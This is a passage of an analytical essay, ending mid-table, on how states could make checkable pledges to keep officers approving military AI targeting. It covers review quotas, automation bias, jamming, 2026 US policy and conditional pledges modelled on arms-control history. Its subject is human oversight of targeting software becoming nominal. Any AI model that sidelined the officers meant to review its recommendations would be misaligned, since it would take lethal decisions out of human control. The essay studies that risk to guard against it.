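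In the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which continued into 2026, the preferred phrase is "meaningful human control". The Cove reports that 42 states endorsed it in a joint statement in September 2025, and that Australia was not among them. Britain also uses the phrase in JSP 936, but makes it depend on context. Two states could therefore adopt it and run their headquarters differently. The talks also concern weapons, so even a strong result might not cover a program that drafts campaign plans.

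### Why broad pledges are hard to test

If A fights for 30 days at 240 strikes a day, its officers approve 7,200 strikes. None of these fall under a pledge about nuclear launch. A pledge of "appropriate human involvement" covers them all, along with every troop movement and campaign plan, but an auditor could struggle to show that any one of them breached it.

A drafter who wants one standard to cover both a crew under missile attack and a staff choosing next week's targets ends up with a vague word like "appropriate". A pledge can set a numerical standard only if it covers similar decisions.

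A state can recover some of the coverage by making several narrow promises, for instance one on nuclear launch, one on planned air strikes and one on sending ground forces across a border. Each can have its own decision-maker and its own test. But officers and lawyers may treat anything the promises don't cover as permitted. B may also relax too much. If a person must launch A's nuclear weapons but software runs A's conventional war, the software could still bring about the crisis in which that person has to decide.

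### Redrafting the REAIM sentence

Suppose A has endorsed the REAIM sentence that software should support human judgement and not replace it. For air and missile strikes, A could publish this instead:

> From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031, in peace and in war, an officer of the rank of major or above will approve each planned air or missile strike on a target on land. The officer must have had no part in proposing the target. Before approving the strike, the officer must keep the target's file open for at least ten minutes and record a reason for the strike that rests on evidence other than the software's recommendation. No officer may approve strikes on more than 30 targets in a twelve-hour shift. A strike is planned if the target's file existed one hour before the weapon's release. Defence against incoming aircraft, missiles and drones is exempt. Any other planned strike that lacks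 a complete record made before release is a breach, and so is any approval above the limit.

The clause about evidence adapts a proposal in The Cove that legal officers ask whether a target is lawful based on information held independently of the AI. The same article suggests that the operator read out the model's name, its confidence score and the source of its data before the commander authorises a strike, and that a second person approve strikes above a set level of risk to civilians. A could add either rule, and each would leave its own entry in the record.

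Under the redrafted pledge, someone who has the records can tell whether A is restrained or delegating. A restrained A, with 12 targets per officer and an hour for each, complies easily. If A is delegating, its one officer accepts 120 recommendations a shift, which is four times the limit, and gives each target a twentieth of the minimum time. An auditor would find the breach on the first day unless somebody had forged the log.

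The redraft also reveals gradual departures from the pledge. Under it, A's 20 daily approving officers can approve at most 600 strikes a day. If the war got worse and A wanted to carry out 2,400 a day, it would have to use 80 approving officers, strike fewer targets, or knowingly break the pledge.

In return A gives up a good deal:

- The redraft says nothing about the campaign plan as a whole, the two armoured divisions, or a decision to widen the war, all of which the REAIM sentence at least touched.
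- It leaves out targets found less than an hour before a strike, when officers are under the most pressure to accept what the software recommends. A could exploit this by opening files late.
- It measures time and paperwork. An officer could keep a file open for ten minutes while drinking coffee, then copy a reason from an intelligence report. Ten minutes will also be too short for some targets, and a minimum can easily become the normal amount.
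- It tells an enemy something useful. If B learns how many approving officers A has, it can work out how many planned strikes A can make in a day without breaking the pledge.

A's generals would probably object most strongly to revealing A's limits. A could keep the limit on targets per officer secret, but then B would no longer know what A had promised. A could instead publish a higher limit, say 60, which would leave more room in a bad week and still rule out the officer who accepts 120.

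A could also keep the REAIM sentence alongside the redraft to guide its own officers on everything the redraft leaves out, but B would have little reason to trust A more because of it.

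## Checking whether a state can keep its pledge under pressure

State A can easily keep its redrafted pledge while it strikes 240 targets a day. Before publishing the pledge, its government should ask whether it would still keep it in a month when the war is going badly, because B will ask the same question. Four pressures seem most likely to make A break the pledge.

| Pressure | What A is tempted to do | Sign inside A's forces | Sign B might see |
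|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of battle | Give the same officers more targets | Minutes per target fall and officers reject almost nothing | Strikes rise sharply (weak evidence) |
| Jammed communications | Let weapons and cut-off units follow the software | New settings for what happens when contact is lost | Drones attack newly arrived targets despite heavy jamming |
| Belief that rivals delegate | Delegate first | Requests for exemptions that cite B's forces | Speeches that cite B's forces |
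| Change of government | Revoke the pledge or let it lapse | Orders to review old policies | Revoked texts, or new ones that never appear |

### Ten times the targets with the same staff

Military officers describe decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the side that completes it faster has an advantage. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC 17 News that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staff have to complete the loop.

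Suppose state A's targeting software sends its proposals to a screening team, which rejects the bad ones and passes the rest to the approving officers. The team has 12 reviewers on ten-hour shifts, so it has 7,200 minutes a day for screening. If the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, each gets 7.2 minutes. If A adds more drones and the software proposes 10,000, each gets about 43 seconds. A would need 120 reviewers to get back to 7.2 minutes.

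A reviewer with 43 seconds can check that the coordinates match the picture but probably can't check how old the picture is, so the screening has become a formality.

This wouldn't violate A's redrafted pledge. The approving officers still receive 240 files a day, have an hour for each, and leave a complete record. But the software's ranking now largely determines which 240 files they see. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of proposals are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors when they have 7.2 minutes per proposal but only 20% when they have 43 seconds. If reviewers discard nothing else and the 240 files are a representative sample of the remaining proposals, two or three bad targets a day reach the approving officers in the first case and about ten in the second. The officers may catch some of them, but in the second case they are working from files that reviewers have barely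 checked.

The design of the screen can also make approval nominal. If rejecting a target requires a written explanation and accepting it takes one click, tired people will accept more. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It proposes a "temporal minimum", which would make semi-autonomous operation the default and full autonomy an exception for particular missions. A's ten-minute rule has a similar aim, but A would have to apply it to screening as well as approval, which would take 167 reviewers at 10,000 proposals a day.

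### How people treat a machine's recommendations

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mostly outside the military. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without an aid. Students with the aid also usually followed its advice when it was wrong, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

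Officers have more experience than students in a simulator, and experience seems to matter. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Giving an army's reviewers a one-day course might therefore make them more likely to rely on AI too much.

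Trained crews have made the same mistake in war. In 2003, US Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

The most detailed account of nominal approval in targeting concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, when the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. At that speed, A's 12 reviewers could get through 21,600 targets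 a day.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders have no logs to check either account against. But the army's description of its rules is compatible with what the officers said about their habits, because analysts can be under orders to examine every target independently and still spend only 20 seconds on each.

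Reports from the 2026 US campaign against Iran are less detailed. Small Wars Journal cites New Yorker reporting that a person needed four clicks to get from identifying a target in Maven to destroying it. Four clicks could take an hour if the person reads carefully between them, so the number shows only how little effort the software requires.

US forces also struck an Iranian girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility. The building had stopped being part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound by 2016. A writer quoted in Small Wars Journal blamed people who had failed to update a database and others who had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". A slower process might have repeated the error, because a reviewer who trusted the database would still have been wrong after an hour. Extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to check evidence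 other than the software's inputs, which is why A's redraft calls for a reason based on such evidence.

A state may not even be able to reconstruct what happened in a strike. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that the Pentagon, when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used. A government with records that poor couldn't know whether it was keeping a pledge like A's.

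To fill the gap, A would have to test its reviewers as well as its software. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that standard evaluations of AI models reveal little about whether operators working under stress and inside a hierarchy over-rely on the software, anchor on a first suggestion, or gradually lose skill. A could plant false targets in the queue, much as airport security software inserts pictures of fake guns into X-ray images, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they rejected 45 of 50 in peacetime and 8 of 50 in the third week of a war, A's commanders would know that approval had become nominal, regardless of the review times recorded in the logs.

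### When contact with headquarters fails

An enemy that jams the pledging state's radio links can cut a drone off from its operator in the last minutes before a strike. The drone can then turn back, continue to a target the operator has already chosen, or find a target for itself. Turning back carries the least risk of breaking the pledge, but it is the worst option militarily because the drone abandons its strike.

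The war in Ukraine shows how strong the temptation to automate is. In a 2025 CSIS report, Kateryna Bondar estimated that drones steering themselves on the final approach hit their targets 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for manually piloted ones. In most of these systems the operator still picks the target before the drone takes over, so a military can get much of this accuracy without letting software choose targets. Both sides have also flown drones controlled through long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming doesn't affect.

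The first version of Directive 3000.09, from 2012, sensibly required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not select and engage new targets by itself if the platform lost contact. A state could adopt the same clause, and an auditor could check compliance by jamming the weapon's communications on a test range.

Jamming can also cut a brigade off from headquarters. If that lasts two days, its officers could make their own decisions or follow whatever plan their local copy of the software produces. A's redraft holds up fairly well here, because it requires only an officer of the rank of major or above, and a brigade has several. But under the redraft, a strike without a complete record is also a breach. If the log is on a server at headquarters, even a brigade that meant to keep the pledge would have to stop fighting or break it. A should let units keep the log locally, and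 should name who decides when the usual officer is out of reach, because otherwise the decision may fall to a program.

### The US record in 2026

Officials often justify faster adoption of AI by pointing to rivals. A belief that rivals delegate military judgment to AI puts pressure on a pledge whether or not the belief is true. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump accused competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The word "human" appears nowhere else in the memorandum, and the public text offers no evidence for the charge. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators some weeks earlier that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" in AI, including in targeting. The Congressional Research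 Service likewise links possible US development of lethal autonomous weapons to whether competitors develop them.

Any new version of Directive 3000.09, whether the one ordered within 90 days or a later yearly revision, must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but doesn't require a person to do either. It does hold commanders accountable for meeting its obligations.

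The 90 days ended on September 3. No text is public, so outsiders still cannot tell what the new version changes or whether the Pentagon has finished it. In a letter sent a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

Yearly review can help keep the directive current. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months. But a rival can now rely on the directive for only about a year at a time.

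The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, President Joe Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security, "and associated guidance", without naming the guidance. The most likely candidate is the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Biden's memorandum called for this framework as a subsidiary document, and the White House released the two together, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*.

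The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had made this promise in nearly the same words, but the framework made it an instruction to the agencies that would have to keep it. Officials could waive some of the framework's requirements for up to a year at a time, but not this one.

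Directive 3000.09 still governed the weapons themselves, but other parts of the framework dealt with nominal approval more directly than the directive does. Before using AI for high-impact purposes, agencies had to develop training and other processes to counter automation bias. Trained people had to oversee AI estimates of civilian casualties before a strike. The Pentagon also had to publish how many waivers it had granted each year, which a foreign rival could have tracked.

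The rescission is poor evidence that the United States wants to automate nuclear launch. In May, a month earlier, the administration had repeated the human-in-the-loop promise to the NPT conference. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House said it dropped Biden's memorandum because of "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors, neither of which concerns nuclear weapons. The classified annex that NSPM-11 also ordered may contain a similar prohibition. But the published instruction lasted less than 20 months, and its removal was apparently a side effect of a dispute about other things. A rival should probably worry more about losing a clause this way than about a president openly renouncing it.

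Institutions can outlast a government's policies, and the Pentagon is building one around autonomy. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become the military's 12th combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct US forces (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Earlier in the year, he had spoken of a smaller "sub-unified command", according to Common Dreams. Each service will set up a component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

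Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo dated November 30 that sets the command's timetable. The Pentagon is to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is to reach its first operational capability by October 1. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

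The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. This mission doesn't transfer any decisions to software, and training specialists could even make operators better at judging what their machines are doing. Still, the command will have a four-star officer, a budget and career paths that depend on autonomous warfare. If it fields drones much faster than it trains operators, each operator will have less attention for each drone and will face the same problem as the reviewers who had 43 seconds per target.

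### Whether automation makes threats more believable

A state might also give up human judgment on purpose, to frighten a rival. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat nobody would sanely carry out can still work if the person making it might lose control. An automated launch system takes this further by removing the leader's final decision, which bargaining theorists call tying one's own hands. If state A's leader threatens nuclear war over a small territory, state B may expect the leader to back down at the last moment, but a machine set to launch when B's troops cross a line would launch anyway.

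Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested the idea in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) through survey experiments on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia. Some respondents read about a nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system, and others about a threat that left people in control or was ambiguous. The results supported Schelling's logic, as automation could make the threat more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz regard such systems as extremely dangerous and present the finding as a warning.

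Surveys of serving legislators are rare, and legislators are much closer to the people who would face such a threat than the usual sample of students. But they were answering a questionnaire, without incoming missiles or advisers to consult. They also had little reason to doubt that the automated system in the scenario existed, whereas a real rival would have many. If B can't verify that a person controls A's weapons, it can't easily verify that a machine does, and A would have an obvious motive to bluff. The threat would also be much weaker if B suspected that A's leader had kept a hidden off switch, which any sensible leader would want.

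The experiment also concerns only one kind of decision, the launch of nuclear weapons. A machine that launches them when B crosses a border might deter B from crossing, but software that approves 240 air strikes a day doesn't commit A to anything B could avoid by giving way. The finding therefore gives A a reason to hesitate before pledging human control of nuclear launch, but hardly a reason to delegate the rest of its command to machines.

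### Why commanders may keep people deciding anyway

A's officers have their own reasons to keep people in charge, since unreliable software can kill the soldiers who use it and miss the enemy. Horowitz told NOTUS that the coming revision of the directive didn't worry him much, because he trusted the military to put reliability first. In a US Navy test, a rogue drone caused a tugboat to capsize, according to Tech Policy Press. Officers who saw that would be reluctant to give the same software more authority. Gallego adds in his letter that the United States could lose access to foreign bases and airspace after an accident involving allies or civilians.

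In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy in one place. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, but that letting it make the decision would be a mistake, because close combat depends on reading intentions in a chaotic scene. The story could also be used against his argument, as an example of human judgment failing despite every advantage. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in emptier settings such as the open ocean, so his argument doesn't rule them out for a good deal of warfare.

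Legal responsibility also gives commanders a reason to read the file before approving a strike, since they may face a court martial for a bad one. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The motive is weaker if investigators rarely ask how long the officer spent on the file, or if everyone on the shift approves targets at the same speed. An officer can also be formally responsible for 840 targets in a ten-hour shift, at 43 seconds each, without having time to assess most of them properly.

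These reasons are more valuable to B than a speech because they would hold even if A had never made a pledge. But the argument from reliability weakens each time the software improves, and once A's generals believe the software outperforms their staff, professional caution may lead them to delegate. B should expect A's officers to resist delegation longest in settings such as a crowded street, where a machine's mistakes are visible and can be traced to a particular person. They will probably resist least when screening long target lists, where a bad entry is hard to trace to anyone.

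## Choosing between a conditional and an unconditional pledge

A's generals might accept the redrafted pledge and still ask why they should keep it if B lets software approve strikes. The redraft binds A from 2027 to 2031, in peace and in war, whatever B does. A could instead make a pledge that holds only as long as B does not let software approve strikes.

Governments often don't say whether a pledge is conditional. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "SI", the administration's term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Outsiders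 therefore can't tell whether the United States would consider itself free to delegate such actions to AI if it concluded that China was doing so.

### Five forms of pledge

An unconditional pledge binds a state regardless of what its rival does, while a conditional pledge binds it only as long as a stated condition holds, usually that the rival shows the same restraint. A state can also set an end date, include an escape clause, or invite its rival to take a matching step.

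| Form | What A could write | What releases A |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | "Whatever other states do" | Nothing |
| Conditional | "For as long as officers approve B's planned strikes" | A's finding that they no longer do |
| Expiring | "To 31 December 2031" | The date |
| With an escape clause | "A may suspend this pledge after 30 days' public notice" | A's own announcement |
| Inviting a matching step | "If B adopts this rule, A will lower its limit from 30 targets a shift to 20" | Nothing, but A's next step depends on B |

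A state can combine these. The redraft is unconditional and has an expiry date.

A condition protects A from exploitation. If B delegates and its forces become faster, A can delegate too without breaking its word. The condition also gives B a reason to hold back, because B would lose A's restraint by delegating. Both benefits depend on A finding out what B does.

With an unconditional pledge, A doesn't have to judge B's conduct, so a mistaken intelligence report can't end the pledge, and a minister who wants to drop it can't use B as a pretext. But A stays bound even if it learns for certain that B is delegating.

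An expiry date lets A leave without accusing anyone, and each renewal gives B some evidence that A's present government still supports the pledge. But B has to plan for the possibility that A won't renew. An escape clause lets a leader under pressure withdraw openly, which is better for B than a secret breach. But A would probably use it in a crisis, and 30 days' notice would then amount to a warning that software was about to take over some of A's decisions.

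### How false alarms end a pledge that both sides keep

Suppose A makes its pledge conditional and B complies throughout. A's analysts can't see who approves B's strikes, so they rely on intercepted messages, defectors and guesses. If they have a 0.10 probability of wrongly reporting a breach each year, the probability that A's pledge survives all five years of the redraft is 0.90⁵, or about 0.59.

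If B makes the same kind of pledge and its analysts are equally fallible, both pledges last five years only if neither side raises a false alarm. The probability of that is 0.59 × 0.59, or about 0.35, if the errors are independent. One false alarm is enough to end both pledges, because if A withdraws by mistake and starts to delegate, B then has a valid reason to withdraw too.

The errors may not be independent, since a border clash could alarm both intelligence services in the same week. Correlated errors would raise the chance that both pledges survive five years, to at most 0.59, but a larger share of the failures would occur during crises, when the pledges matter most.

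A could require stronger evidence before it declares a breach. Suppose its analysts reduce each year's evidence to a single score, and A declares a breach when the score passes a threshold. The scores are normally distributed, with the same spread whether or not B is delegating, but the mean is one standard deviation higher if it is. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold, assuming that errors are independent from year to year.

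| False alarm, per year | Real breach caught, per year | Both pledges survive five years if both sides comply | B delegates for five years without A noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Under the strictest standard, false alarms almost disappear, but B can probably delegate for the whole term without being caught. The last column is also optimistic, because a deception that fools A's analysts one year will often fool them the next. Only better evidence, which would move the two curves further apart, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

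### The dispute over a small explosion in 2020

Nuclear testing shows that restraint can weaken when monitoring is good but insufficient. The United States has observed a voluntary testing moratorium since 1992. In October 2025, Trump said it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, which in effect made the moratorium conditional. In February 2026, a State Department official accused China of having conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020.

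Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the international monitoring system recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart on that day. The system can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tons of TNT and above. The head of the organisation that runs it said these events were far below that level, so its data couldn't establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found one signal from the region of China's old test site with features that fit an explosion, but natural earthquakes can produce similar ones, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

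The US official alleged that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle it. In rock, this can cut the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, according to a 2012 study by the US National Academies, so a 300-ton test could look like one of 8 to 15 tons. Records from known test sites can help seismologists detect much smaller explosions there, but people could still dispute what a faint signal showed.

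China called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Eleven days after the United States made the accusation public, an official said it was ready to carry out low-yield tests, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). In August, the same official was still citing suspected Chinese tests to justify US preparations, Salem reported in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (2026). Whether or not the accusation is true, a disputed signal from six years earlier had become an argument for ending a restraint that had lasted more than three decades. The nuclear powers had long accused one another of tests too small to detect reliably, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026).

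Governments have also tried to improve the evidence. US scientists blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). In May, France, Britain and the United States proposed talks among the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT on detecting tests of any size. Talks became less likely in October, when the US mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty" (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026).

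A condition about delegation would be far harder to monitor, since even a small nuclear test shakes the ground.

### Reciprocal steps from Osgood to New START

*Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (Osgood, 1960) proposed a way for rivals to begin cooperating before they trust each other. One side takes a small conciliatory step on its own and invites the other to reciprocate. If the other does, the first side takes a slightly riskier step. Each step has to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state that takes it, so a rival that takes the concession without reciprocating gains little, and the first side learns something from the rival's response.

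President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's work, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. The pledge was conditional, but the condition concerned explosions that spread radioactive fallout around the world. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests.

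On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The United States withdrew about 1,700 artillery rounds and short-range missile warheads from Europe and destroyed them, took tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines, and ended the alert of its strategic bombers. These steps were unconditional, but Bush listed others that the Soviet Union could take in return. Mikhail Gorbachev answered on October 5 with cuts that went further than the most optimistic US officials had predicted. Bush and Boris Yeltsin each announced further cuts in January 1992.

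Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, reports that the US stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later. NTI estimates that Washington and Moscow may have withdrawn a total of 17,000 tactical weapons. Gorbachev also made two offers conditional on US reciprocity, one on air-delivered weapons and one on naval weapons, but the United States accepted neither.

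The Soviet and Russian half of the exchange is much less certain. Gorbachev promised to move some warheads to "central storage", which many US observers expected to mean sites far from operational bases. It seems to have meant only that a different branch of the defence ministry controlled them. The two governments shared progress reports at first, but Russia's grew less informative, and then the reporting stopped. In 2026, US Strategic Command estimated that Russia had up to 2,000 theatre warheads, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

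The US officials whom Koch interviewed still considered the initiatives a success, because the US had been willing to make its cuts alone. Many of Bush's commanders no longer wanted the weapons he was giving up, and earlier that month the Senate had voted against funding three missile programmes that he then cancelled. The initiatives would have been a much worse deal for the US if its security had depended on Russia keeping its commitments.

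Gorbachev's reply also included a one-year moratorium on nuclear tests. That year ended long ago, but Moscow has acknowledged no test since October 1990. An expiry date can evidently make a first step easier without limiting how long the restraint lasts.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to the limits of New START, their last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026 without a formal US reply. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia then said it would respect the limits "only as long as" the United States did. A US official quoted by RFE/RL denied that the two sides had any informal agreement. Russia's condition at least refers to published numerical limits, and compliance with them can be partly checked by satellite.

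### Two unconditional pledges

China has promised since its first nuclear test, in 1964, never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances", and it repeated the promise in a white paper in November 2025. It has maintained that pledge through every change in US and Soviet forces. China has also proposed a mutual no-first-use agreement among the five recognised nuclear powers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, but its own pledge doesn't depend on their agreement.

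American analysts have still doubted China's no-first-use pledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation* found the policy not credible in some situations, and reported that some Chinese officials privately considered a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces equivalent to a nuclear one. On that view, China could respond to such an attack by using nuclear weapons first and deny breaking its pledge.

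The size of China's arsenal used to offer some reassurance, because a small force is better suited to retaliation than to a first strike. Chinese leaders before Xi appeared to keep to that restraint, according to *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026). China is now building up its forces with little explanation, as the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes. The build-up doesn't breach the pledge, but it removes one of the few visible reasons to believe it. A's pledge could lose credibility in the same way if A kept its promise to the letter but cut the staff who give approval to the minimum.

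The other example concerns conduct that everyone can see. On April 18, 2022, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles fired directly at satellites. The White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) attached no condition to the promise and called on other nations to do the same. Canada and several other US allies made the same promise within months, but Russia and China did not.

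Any breach of the U.S. pledge to abstain from anti-satellite tests would be obvious. A Russian test five months before the pledge left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *U.S. To Abstain From ASAT Tests In Call For Space Norms* (2022). The United States has not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, although Congress has never written the restraint into law, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*.

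The United States could have made its 2022 pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests conditional, since it would have known at once if Russia tested again. It had little reason to, because such tests bring few military benefits (Federation of American Scientists, *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, 2026). The pledge is also narrow. It does not forbid operating weapons in orbit, which the United States acknowledged doing in September 2026 (CNA, *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race*, 2026).

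### When a condition is worth adding

A can compare what a condition saves with what it costs. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B delegates, *d* the probability that A detects this if it happens, and *f* the probability of a false alarm if B is restrained. Let *L* be what A loses by staying restrained while B delegates, and *V* what A loses by dropping its pledge while B is restrained. A condition is worth adding if

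*d* × *p* × *L* > *f* × (1 − *p*) × *V*.

The left side is the loss A avoids by catching B when it delegates, and the right side is the loss from wrongly abandoning the pledge when B is restrained.

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *f* is 0.10 and *V* is 10 in some unit of military and political value. The best form of pledge then depends on *L* and on how well A can detect delegation.

| Loss from being restrained alone (*L*) | B's conduct fairly visible (*d* = 0.80) | B's conduct invisible (*d* = 0.10) |
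|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unconditional | Unconditional |
| 20 | Conditional | Unconditional |
| 50 | Conditional | No pledge |

In the right-hand column, A's analysts report a breach equally often whether or not B is delegating, so a conditional pledge would have A leave at random. Adding the condition would make sense only if *L* were above 40, but A would then do better to make no pledge. If A can't observe B's conduct, it should therefore choose between an unconditional pledge and none.

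The formula leaves out two effects that are hard to quantify. A condition may discourage B from delegating, which favours a conditional pledge when detection is good. A condition also gives a pretext to any later government that wants to withdraw from the pledge, which matters most when the evidence is poor.

A state that would lose a lot by being restrained alone, and cannot see whether its rival is restrained, can narrow its pledge until the potential loss is small. The redraft already does this by exempting missile defence, where A could lose a ship or a base if approval is slow. For the planned strikes that remain, A would mostly need extra approving officers if it alone were restrained, 60 of them to carry out 2,400 strikes a day. That is a modest burden in a war of that size, so A should make this part of its pledge unconditional, as the United States did when it renounced biological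 weapons in 1969. A could keep the expiry date and invite B to adopt the same rule.

A conditional pledge is better suited to drones that choose their own targets after losing contact with an operator. A could lose a great deal by forgoing them alone, and B's use of them would leave some evidence, such as strikes on newly arrived vehicles under heavy jamming. Because drones controlled through fibre-optic cables can also make such strikes, A could require wreckage from several of them, with no trace of cable, before treating the condition as broken.

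## Attaching costs that a delegating state would not pay

A gives up nothing by publishing an unconditional pledge on planned strikes, and a delegating state would publish the same pledge. To believe A, B needs to see A do something that only a restrained state would find worthwhile.

### Why free promises persuade so little

Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that Schelling treated credibility as a bargaining problem. A buyer gains if the seller believes his price is final, whether or not it is, so the seller has little reason to believe him. Schelling's remedy was to make backing out impossible or damaging to whoever made the commitment. He wrote that a state making a threat should "leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". A pledge to keep human judgment in military command needs some of the same rigidity. Officers remain free to judge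 each strike, but the government must have very little freedom to take that decision away from them.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of making a statement costly. A state sinks costs when it incurs them now, whatever happens later. It ties its hands when it arranges to incur costs later only if it breaks its word. Fearon thought leaders should generally prefer tying hands where they can, because an honest leader who does so never incurs the cost.

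*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) uses a model of crisis bargaining to show that free statements can change a rival's beliefs when the rival can do more than back down or stand firm, such as arm or find allies. A hostile statement then risks provoking one of these responses, which is presumably why the rival takes it seriously. A reassuring statement carries no such risk, so A can't count on it having the same effect.

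A promise not to do something is also weak evidence if nobody wants to do it. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons "low-hanging fruit" because national leaders are unlikely to let a machine decide whether to use them anyway.

### Four ways of paying

Fearon's two types of cost differ in when the state incurs them and in whether they depend on what it does later. Quek (2020) pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that these two differences allow four combinations.

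| | Due whatever the state does | Depends on what the state does |
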